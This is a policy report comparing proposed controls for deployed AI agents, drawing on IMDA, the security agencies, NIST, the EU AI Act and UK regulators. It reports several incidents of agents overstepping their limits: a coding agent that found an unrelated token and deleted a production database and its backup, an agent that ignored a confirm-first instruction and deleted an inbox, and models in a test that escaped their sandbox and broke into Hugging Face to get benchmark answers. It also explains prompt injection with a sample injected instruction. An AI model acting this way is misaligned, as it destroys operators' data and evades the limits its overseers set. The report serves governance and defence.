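# Controls for governing deployed AI agents: what regulators and frameworks propose, and where each control acts

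## What is an AI agent made of, and what counts as a control?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, with limited human direction. The model is usually a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Companies use agents to write and release code, answer customers and handle routine office work. Because an agent changes things in the world, the organisation that puts it to use (the deployer, whether it built or bought the agent) needs some way to govern the agent's actions as well as its words. Controls are the measures that do this, and regulators, security agencies, standards bodies and researchers have proposed many of them.

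No definition of an AI agent is generally accepted. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead describes common features of agents. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, similarly distinguishes systems that pursue a goal from systems that respond to one prompt at a time in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026).

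Suppose a customer writes to a shop asking for a refund on a faulty kettle. A chatbot drafts a reply agreeing to the refund. A member of staff reads the draft, corrects it if necessary, sends it and makes the payment separately. An agent looks up the order, compares the purchase date with the refund policy, instructs the payment system and then writes to the customer. If the model misreads the policy, staff can still correct the chatbot's draft, but the agent will already have made a wrong payment.

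A chatbot's words alone can still cost a company money. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare up to 90 days after flying. That harm occurred only because the customer relied on the answer. An agent's misreading can have consequences without a person acting on it first.

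### From eight components to five layers

IMDA breaks an agent into eight components. The model interprets inputs and works out what to do. Instructions set the agent's role and limits in ordinary language, typically in a system prompt, which accompanies every request. Memory holds information from earlier interactions or outside knowledge sources. Planning and reasoning is the model's trained ability to produce a series of steps for a task. Tools let the agent write files, query databases, operate devices or make transactions, and one agent can serve as a tool for another. Protocols are standard ways for agents to exchange messages with tools and each other. The best known protocol for tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

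The remaining two components are for safety. One is controls, and the other is logging and monitoring. IMDA added both to the list in its May 2026 revision, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

The list of eight parts is awkward for tracing a request through to its effect, and it leaves out the person who makes the request and the system that changes. Five layers, which together form the agent stack, work better.

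| Layer | What it holds | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | The channel through which people set goals and see results | The customer's message; the screen where staff follow the case |
| Instructions, data and memory | Instructions, memory and whatever material the agent fetches | The refund policy, the order record, notes on earlier complaints |
| Model and planning | The model and its planning and reasoning | A plan: find the order, check the date, pay, reply |
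| Tools and protocols | The tools, and the formats for calling them | Calls to the order database, the payment service and the email system |
| Actions in outside systems | Effects that outlast the agent's run | Money leaves the account; an email reaches the customer |

Logging and monitoring cover all five layers. A log of only the bottom layer would show that a payment went out. To find out why, an investigator also needs the text the model received and the plan it produced.

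The main reason for separating the layers is that faults move between them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical support-ticket agent that looks up customer accounts. The deployer adds a scheduling component from another supplier and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on earlier permission decisions, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The fault starts in the tools and leads to money going to the wrong people, and a better model would not obviously have prevented it.

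Engineers call the software around the model its harness. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) uses the word for the planning, tool use, output checking and coordination of several agents that surround one or more models. In the stack, the harness is most of what lies between the user and the outside systems, apart from the model. The directorate cites results on cyber security benchmarks such as CyberGym as evidence that a well-built harness can matter as much to capability as the model does, and it reports that mid-tier models in a good harness can match top-tier ones. This evidence comes from finding and exploiting software flaws, so applying the claim to refund agents requires some inference. Even so, a safety assessment of the model covers only part of the agent, and a deployer who adds a tool or rewrites the planning software has changed the agent even if the model stays the same.

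### Action space and autonomy

Two agents with identical components can differ greatly in what they can do. IMDA distinguishes two properties, action space and autonomy. An agent's action space is the full set of actions that its tools and permissions allow. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to pursue its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. IMDA illustrates the difference with four versions of a software-engineering agent.

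| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read any one of them; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a problem; cannot write files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases features and fixes by itself |

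The agent at the bottom left acts freely but can do very little damage. The one at the top right could do serious damage, but a person or a procedure controls each step. IMDA's list of risk factors links the scope of an agent's actions to how bad a failure would be, and autonomy to how likely one is. The action space grows with each system the agent can reach, and grows further when the agent can write to a system as well as read from it. Agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard have an especially large action space, since they can do nearly anything a person could do at the same computer.

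An agent's real action space can differ from the one its operator intended. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an example, drawing on an interview with Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026, a coding agent at the company was working in a staging environment, a copy of the live system for trying out changes, when it hit a mismatch in its credentials. The agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token permitted every operation on the infrastructure provider's interface, including deletion, and the volume had the same name in staging and in production. Nine seconds later, the production database and its backup were gone. PocketOS had meant the agent to work in staging, but the token let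 it perform any operation on the provider's interface, including in production.

A capable model may also find a way past the boundary. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI test of maximum cyber capability in which models exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to escape their test environment and reach the internet. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the solution to the benchmark. OpenAI had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off, so the episode is poor evidence about agents in ordinary use, but it does show that a permission can fail when the software that enforces it has a flaw.

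### Prompt injection

Outsiders can also try to steer an agent, using only text. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish which parts it should follow as instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material that an agent reads, and the agent wrongly treats that text as instructions. For example, a message to the refund agent might include a line, below the complaint about the kettle, telling it to skip the date check and pay double.

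The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Malicious instructions can also arrive in web search results or in a tool's reply to the model. The attacker needs no password because the agent already has access. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy" because someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. The harm depends on the action space, so the same instructions fed to the chatbot would only produce a strange draft that a member of staff could delete.

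### What counts as a control

IMDA uses "control" narrowly, for things that limit an agent's action space and autonomy: access controls, guardrails and human approvals. This report compares proposals from many bodies, so it defines a control more broadly, as a rule, process or technical mechanism that limits, checks, records or corrects what an agent does. This includes tests before release, logs and the appointment of a responsible manager.

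A written instruction to the model also counts as a control, though a weak one. PocketOS had explicit safety rules in its project configuration. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, reproduces one that the agent cited afterwards. It forbade destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule did not cover the deletion, which went through the infrastructure provider's interface. ICAEW also recounts how Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent built on the open-source platform OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and then had to switch off her computer to stop it deleting her inbox. The set-up had worked on a small dummy inbox, but by her account the real one was so large that the agent lost the instruction.

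Two anecdotes are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the mechanism is clear enough. An instruction sits in the second layer of the stack and works only if the model keeps following it. IMDA therefore prefers limits that operate outside the model, so that a forbidden tool cannot run regardless of what the model outputs. It makes an exception for risks that fixed rules capture badly, such as harmful content, where using a second model as a checker may work better.

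People also use "control" loosely to mean the aim behind a mechanism or the records it produces. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes these meanings using the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. A governance objective is the aim, in this case that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders. A technical control is a mechanism that serves the aim, such as showing the agent only the directory of approved vendors. A guardrail is a technical control that intervenes while the agent is running, such as a check of the vendor's number just before the order goes out. Assurance evidence is material showing that the check exists and ran, such as a signed record of the lookup, the decision and the order.

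Koch counts approval gates as runtime controls, while IMDA lists human approvals separately from guardrails. This report uses IMDA's distinction, which is more convenient because a check that waits for a person fails in different ways from one that runs automatically. A guardrail here is an automatic check that can block or change an agent's input, plan or action while the agent is running. Human approval is a point at which the system cannot proceed until a person agrees to a specific action.

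To turn an objective into something an engineer can build and an auditor can inspect, Koch writes each control as a tuple of seven items:

$$\kappa = \langle a, x, r, \phi, \delta, \epsilon, o \rangle$$

Here $a$ is whoever acts, $x$ the type of action, $r$ the resource it affects, $\phi$ the condition to check, $\delta$ the decision (allow, deny, escalate, log only or rewrite), $\epsilon$ the evidence to keep and $o$ the accountable owner. For the shop, $a$ is the refund agent, $x$ is issuing a payment and $r$ is the shop's account. The condition $\phi$ might be that the order exists, is under 30 days old and cost less than £100. The decision $\delta$ is to allow the payment if the condition holds and otherwise to escalate it to a person. The evidence $\epsilon$ is a log entry with the order number and the outcome, and $o$ is the head of customer service. In these terms, the PocketOS rule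 specifies a type of action and a condition, but nothing outside the model makes the decision.

Some objectives cannot be handled this way. Koch's buying agent must also rank suppliers fairly, but no precise condition captures fairness, so Koch assigns that objective to periodic audits and human review. Koch also warns that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent still lacks meaningful controls at runtime, and that showing a guardrail ran does not prove safety. The paper is a design proposal, and Koch has not yet tested the method on live deployments.

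Controls also differ in when they take effect. Preventive controls stop an action before it happens, detective controls reveal it, and corrective controls halt or undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends all three: minimum permissions and approval points, monitoring and alerts for unusual behaviour, and ways to interrupt an agent and reverse its actions. At PocketOS, detection didn't help because nine seconds is too short for a person to notice a problem and respond. The same command also destroyed the backup, which was the obvious corrective measure. The remaining options were prevention or a second backup that the token couldn't reach.

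### Five categories of control

The proposals for governing agents fit reasonably well into five categories, though this grouping is for convenience and is not an official scheme. IMDA, for instance, groups its advice under risk assessment, human accountability, technical measures and user responsibilities. Governance controls establish who is answerable for an agent, what it may do and who must approve its actions. Validation controls test whether an agent is fit for its intended use, before release and after changes. Audit controls are the records and independent reviews that let someone reconstruct and judge what an agent did. Resilience controls contain, stop or reverse the effects of a failure. Transparency controls give information about an agent to its users, the people it affects, regulators or the public.

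Access control and human approval each fall into several categories. Someone with authority has to decide that the refund agent may pay out up to £100, which is governance. Testers then try a payment of £101 to see whether the system refuses it, and the limit caps the loss on any one payment if an injected instruction gets through. Security guidance describes the aim of access control as least privilege, which means an agent has only the access its current task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. For human approval, an organisation must choose the approver, give that person enough information to judge the request, and record the answer. IMDA suggests also measuring how often approvers say no, because a very low rate may mean they have stopped reading the requests.

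## Who has proposed controls for agents, and what force do they have?

Almost everything public bodies have written specifically about AI agents is voluntary. The rules that bind deployers are mostly older or more general: consumer law, data protection, financial regulation and, in the European Union, a law covering AI systems of every kind. A shop in London or Singapore that gave its refund agent no spending limit would probably not break any rule specific to agents, but it could easily break another rule if the agent mishandled a customer's money or data.

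Voluntary guidance can still have some effect. A large customer can write a framework into its contracts, and a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look at what official bodies recommended at the time. But somebody has to choose to use the guidance, and a deployer that ignores it faces no penalty for that alone.

### Guidance written for agents

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the IMDA framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry, MDDI, described it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses deploying agents. IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. The framework is for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Compliance is voluntary,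 but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law notes in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

The framework's four headings run from risk assessment to the responsibilities of users. On accountability, IMDA's main concern is automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well so far. IMDA considers it impractical at scale for people to watch everything an agent does, so it recommends human approval at chosen checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works.

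Much of what IMDA added in version 1.5 concerns slow or indirect failures, including faults that arise between several agents, small changes that have outsized effects in a complex system, and staff losing the skill to do the work themselves. Recovery gets less attention, and no heading deals with restoring a system after a failure, although the risk assessment covers how reversible an agent's actions are.

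The security agencies' guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, followed in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, including organisations that design or use agents, but creates no legal duty.

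The agencies group the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They arrange their recommendations by stage, from design through development and deployment to operation. As security agencies, they focus mainly on attackers and excessive access. Their guidance has no heading on what to tell customers, or on biased and unfair actions, which IMDA counts as one of its five types of harm.

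OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published a third list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. It covers ten classes of risk, including hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory, with ways to reduce each. OWASP is not a regulator, so the list has force only where a buyer or a security tester adopts it. It helps testers decide what to attack but is much less useful for establishing who is answerable.

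### Low-risk tasks only, or wider use under controls?

IMDA and the security agencies disagree about which tasks to give an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest that organisations consider cutting back or dropping a repetitive process instead of automating it. Their introduction sets no threshold for low risk.

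IMDA sets no such limit and instead asks deployers to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the benefits. It accepts that ordinary software with a fixed procedure suits some jobs better than an agent does, but otherwise allows agents to do more consequential work under tighter controls.

IMDA gives the example of Dayos, a Singapore company that replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, including corrections to how systems exchange data, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it is applied. The agent does not handle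 the remaining 10%, which includes changes to live systems, security and permissions.

Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study is good evidence that a company can run such a scheme, but it gives no error rate, so it does little to show that the scheme is safe. Dayos's classification of password resets as low in severity and fully reversible is also debatable, because attackers often target help desks to get a password reset, and staff cannot reverse the theft of any data the attacker then reads.

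The refund agent reads personal data and moves money, so on a strict reading of the agencies' advice the shop should not use it at all. Under IMDA's approach, the shop could let it issue refunds of up to £100 and require human approval for larger ones.

In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. IMDA advises against running OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform, unmodified in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. The security agencies acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and one of their scenarios involves an agent that manages procurement approvals. Part of their advice is therefore about securing uses they would prefer organisations to avoid. Their caution seems right for a deployer that has not checked whether its limits work, as PocketOS had not, but it is harder to justify as a general rule for payments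 that are small, capped and easy to recover.

### Technical standards

Guidance leaves a lot to interpretation, so a company that wants something more exact will look for a standard. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. Federal agencies must use it for their own systems, and many companies use it by choice.

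In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its SP 800-53 catalogue to AI through control overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with guidance, tailored from a standard baseline. For example, SP 800-53 already contains a control on least privilege, and an overlay for agents could spell out what that means when a language model that an email can mislead holds the permissions.

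In early December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no draft overlay for single agents or systems of several agents. These are two of the five use cases NIST plans to cover, along with generative AI assistants, predictive AI, and controls for AI developers. The most advanced item on the page was an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST released for discussion in January 2026, before any formal first draft.

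On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September told federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The "SI agents" on the current page are ordinary AI agents, and documents from before the change keep the old name. The project's aim is still to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so even a complete set of overlays would leave fairness and consumer protection mostly to other documents.

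NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which focuses more on voluntary standards and shared protocols for agents than on lists of controls. It places no duties on deployers.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets general requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits that govern an organisation's use of AI. Adoption is voluntary, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation complies. The certificate shows that the organisation has a process for handling AI risk, but not that a particular agent stays within its limits.

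### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The EU AI Act is binding law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It has no separate rules for agents, so it regulates them as AI systems, and the duties that apply depend mainly on what people use the agent for.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, can also be high-risk. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must manage risks throughout the system's life, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. The deployer must keep the logs and assign competent people to oversee the system.

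Refunding a kettle falls into none of these areas, so almost none of these duties would apply to the shop's agent. They would apply if a bank used much the same software to decide who gets a loan.

Classifying systems by purpose works well for software with one job, but a general agent is harder to classify. A company might buy an agent for office work and then have it rank job applications. Under the Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An office manager could make such a change unknowingly, with a one-sentence instruction to the agent.

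EU lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the first substantial amendment to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply. The lawmakers explain in the recitals that late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. The dates are now as follows.

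| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Making sure people know they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated text, images, audio and video, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Risk management, logging, human oversight and other high-risk duties, for stand-alone systems in the listed areas | 2 December 2027 |
| The same high-risk duties, for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

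The high-risk dates come from Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extra time for the transparency duties covered only the marking of generated content, not the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

Transparency is therefore the part of the Act that currently matters most to ordinary business agents. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July. When announcing them, the European Commission (2026) named AI agents alongside chatbots as systems that interact with people, so it almost certainly intends the transparency duty to cover them. The Commission and national authorities have been able to enforce most of the Act since 2 August.

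The amending regulation also loosened two provisions that bear on agents. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The regulation also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk. The term no longer covers systems used only for user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience. An agent that orders spare parts for a factory machine would therefore not become high-risk merely because the manufacturer built it into the machine.

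The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, predates the AI Act and already applies in full wherever an agent handles personal data. Spain's data protection authority issued a 71-page technical guide to agents in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here*, the guide covers prompt injection and automated decisions about individuals, and lists recommended technical measures.

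Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises a number of global technology companies on behalf of the whole EU. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, it said it had been engaging with such companies about agents in recent weeks. For a personal assistant that reads its user's email, the commission's oversight may be a more immediate constraint than the AI Act.

### Existing duties in the United Kingdom

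The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its regulators apply the powers they already have. The clearest example is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms. The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI. It prefers to rely on principles and outcomes because, in its view, the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

Parliament has put some pressure on that approach. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that it was not confident the UK financial system was ready for a major AI incident. More than 75% of UK financial firms were using AI by then, according to Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*. Sheldon Mills of the FCA led that review, which looked at how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond.

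Mills's final report, published on 6 July, made seven priority recommendations for the FCA (Freshfields, *From assistant to decision-maker*, 2026). It also observed that agents may come to stand between consumers and firms, comparing and recommending products (Freeths, *FCA's Mills Review*). A bank would then be dealing with customers' software that it did not choose and does not control.

The FCA set out its position on agents on 24 November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA is mainly worried about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. Albu (2026) gives a detailed account of the position in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*.

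A regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance whether the firm built the agent or bought it. The firm should be able to show that it understands how autonomous the agent is, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in real time and under stress. The main standard is the Consumer Duty, existing rules that require firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support customers' financial objectives.

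The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers' own agents. A bank needs a way to establish that an instruction comes from an agent, what the customer consented to, and what the agent may do. The bank should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents, and what liability it takes on if it does. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's separate advice to consumers describes several ways to grant an agent authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits.

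Some technology companies may need the FCA's authorisation because agents can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", as the regulator puts it in a statement quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). If an app that only displays a customer's accounts later gains the ability to find and arrange a loan, its developer may need authorisation that it did not need at launch. Albu reports that, in the FCA's view, calling a business a technology provider makes no difference to whether it needs authorisation. The FCA can intervene against unauthorised services, but Parliament decides which activities are regulated.

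None of this adds a legal duty. If a bank's agent causes foreseeable harm, the FCA can act under the Consumer Duty, much as it could if an employee had caused it. The FCA gives firms examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). It also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

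This only partly answers the Treasury Committee. Holding each firm responsible for its own resilience and that of its commercial partners is sensible, but it doesn't establish what would happen if many firms' agents relied on the same model and that model failed.

Outside finance, the shop with the refund agent answers mainly to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) for consumer law, the Information Commission for data protection, and Ofcom for online safety. Together with the FCA, they form the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) that a single AI retail assistant could raise concerns for all four. On 9 March 2026, the CMA published practical guidance for businesses that deploy agents.

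On 30 October the four regulators published a statement on how existing law applies to personal agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). On 16 November they sent ministers a joint letter, in which the DRCF (2026) also described what it expects of firms bringing such products to market. Both documents interpret the law without changing it.

### Existing law or new rules for agents?

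The case for existing law starts from the principle that an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law stays the same however autonomous its agent is. This is the central legal point of *The Future of Agentic AI*, published by the DRCF in March 2026, as summarised in A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI*. A shop cannot avoid a claim by blaming its software, just as Air Canada could not avoid one by blaming its chatbot.

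Existing duties also apply today, whereas a law specific to agents could easily be delayed. The strictest requirements of the EU's AI Act will arrive more than three years after the Act entered into force, because the EU had to wait for the standards that would make them workable. A law on agents would also need a definition of an agent, and there is no agreed one. Many businesses would rather avoid a rule that depends on whether a tool is "agentic". According to Wiggin, they want regulators to set duties that fit the risk, based on what a system does and how autonomous it is.

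The DRCF has also made much of the case for change. In April 2026 it acknowledged that the challenges of agents are outpacing existing oversight, and that agents blur liability, consent and user control, as MLex reports in *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). A customer who presses a "buy" button has consented to that purchase, but if a customer tells an agent in March to keep the kitchen stocked, it is hard to say whether they have consented to a £300 order in June.

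Liability has a similar problem. The DRCF, quoted by Wiggin, observed that autonomy, opaque exchanges between agents and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility". Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* adds that one agent can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial and online safety law at the same time, although lawmakers designed those regimes for separate sectors. Regulators can reduce this problem by working together, as they do through the DRCF, but none of them can extend its powers to cover a gap between two regimes.

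The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner security agencies want organisations to manage agents within established cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, because an agent is still software running on a network. They also concede that relevant standards are immature and that governance designed for human staff does not always apply to agents.

Whether new law is needed depends largely on the kind of gap an agent exposes. Suppose an attacker's text passes through a supplier's scheduling component and causes a shop's agent to send a customer's refund to the wrong person. The shop still owes the customer the refund under existing law. Whether it can recover its loss from the supplier depends on their contract and on whether anyone kept records that show where the fault began. Better records and clearer contracts would help, and regulators can encourage both without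 legislation.

If an agent influences which loan a customer takes but stays just outside the list of regulated financial activities, the FCA cannot require authorisation. Only Parliament can change that list.

Public services may be another gap. Tom Loosemore, who writes about digital government, argues in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) that the norms for agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf should not be a by-product of rules for online shopping. He knew of no senior figure in the UK government who had published a position on this by mid-November. Applying existing law also works better when companies approach regulators before launch. According to the regulators' letter, which Loosemore quotes, some firms had engaged early and constructively, but engagement overall was uneven.

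In early October 2026, Singapore's government maintained that existing guidelines cover the risks of agents (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). It was also considering stronger measures for high-risk uses (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*). At that point, no cyber attack on government agencies by an unsupervised agent had been reported.

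A week later, IMDA launched a starter kit for testing agents in response to reports of agents acting in unintended ways (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). By November, a minister was telling Parliament about work with industry and foreign partners on safeguards and standards (AsiaOne, 2026, *'Who answers for AI agents?'*). The member who raised the matter wanted a national digital identity infrastructure.

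The argument for a general statute on agents looks fairly weak, since the basic duties already exist and a definition would be hard to draft. The argument for narrow additions is stronger, particularly for rules on how to prove what a customer authorised and how to divide liability among suppliers.

### What each document covers

A deployer would need to combine the documents to cover all five categories of control. Governance is the best covered. Transparency to customers is covered mainly by the FCA and the AI Act, while the security agencies provide more on interrupting an agent and undoing its actions. An entry in the table means that the document covers the topic, though some do so in much less detail than others. For the FCA, the binding force comes from the existing duties it applies.

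| Document and its force | Governance | Validation | Audit | Resilience | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA framework (voluntary) | Allocation of responsibility; limits; approval points | Tests before and after release | Logs; audits of human oversight | Bounded access; gradual roll-out | Users learn what the agent can do and what data it can reach |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners (advisory) | Least privilege; approval points | Evaluations designed for agents | Monitoring and alerts | Ways to interrupt the agent and reverse its actions | No separate heading |
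| NIST overlays (planned) | No agent draft | No agent draft | No agent draft | No agent draft | No agent draft |
| FCA approach (existing duties are binding) | Senior managers answerable; firm must understand the agent's autonomy | Optional help with testing from the FCA's AI Lab | Monitoring of customer outcomes | Operational resilience, including partners | Information for consumers; disclaimers about AI-generated advice |
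| EU AI Act (binding; high-risk duties from December 2027) | Risk management; human oversight | Testing as part of risk management | Automatic logs | Ability to stop the system | People must know they are dealing with AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary, with certification) | Policies and roles | Processes for checking systems | Internal audit; outside certification | Corrective action | Information for interested parties |
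| OWASP Top 10 (voluntary) | Little | A list of attacks to test against | Little | Ways to reduce each risk | Little |

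## Who is answerable for an agent, and how is its freedom to act decided?

Before a deployer switches an agent on, it has to decide who answers for the agent and which actions the agent may take without approval. If the shop hasn't decided who answers for its agent, a wrong refund will leave three groups arguing over who is responsible: the customer service team that wanted the agent, the engineers who built it, and the finance staff whose account it pays from.

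### Owners inside the organisation

IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among four groups. Board members and senior executives set the goals, decide which uses and data to allow, and define how staff should escalate problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent. Cyber security teams set minimum safeguards and attack the agent to find its weaknesses. Users attend training, follow the usage policy and report faults.

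When four groups share responsibility for an agent, nobody may be answerable for the result. PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, addresses this by naming a "use case owner" for an internal system in which three agents draft sections of reports. The owner confirms that the business needs the system and that the system is fit for its purpose, and stays accountable for how people use and oversee it. A technology risk team advises on access and safeguards, a development team builds and maintains the software, and staff check each draft before relying on it.

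An owner also needs enough power to do the job. A head of customer service who can't suspend the refund agent or see its error reports is answerable for it in name only.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to write legal accountability and risk ownership into their policies. One of their scenarios shows why this should happen in advance. Several agents jointly approve an incorrect payment, and the scattered logs don't show which agent or design choice caused the error. If the company had planned to assign responsibility by tracing the cause, it couldn't do so. Had it named an owner beforehand, it would know who had to deal with the error even though the cause was still unexplained.

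### An inventory of agents

Nobody can answer for an agent they don't know exists. Agents are easy to create, and IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which they multiply without central management. It recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, issued from a central system that also tracks the agent's permissions and records whether it acts independently or for a particular person.

IMDA would tie each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A link to a supervising agent is weak on its own because nobody can discipline an agent, so the chain of supervision has to end with a person or a department.

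A list of approved agents can also stop matching the agents that are actually running. Suppose an engineer copies the refund agent to try out new instructions and forgets to delete the copy, which isn't on the list but still has working payment credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends periodically comparing the list with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent not on the list.

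The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) recommends that financial firms keep an inventory of all their AI, recording where each system is used, who is accountable for it, whether an important service depends on it, and whether it was built in-house or bought. The inventory lets directors identify the systems that matter, since they can't examine every agent. Ropes & Gray also recommends that the board receive reports on those systems' performance, their effect on customers, and any incidents and repairs.

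### Personal accountability in UK finance

Most of this is internal to the firm, and an owner who neglects it risks little more than a bad appraisal. In British financial firms, however, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally answerable to regulators. Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities that defines their area. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that regulators can act against a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in that area, or who breaks the conduct rules, which include taking reasonable steps to keep the business under effective control.

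The regime has no dedicated senior manager for AI, and the regulators told the Treasury Committee that it doesn't need one. In many firms, attention will focus on the chief risk officer and the head of operations, who usually runs technology. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that other managers could avoid responsibility by pointing to those two. If an agent handles insurance claims, the executive responsible for claims is probably answerable for the outcomes as well.

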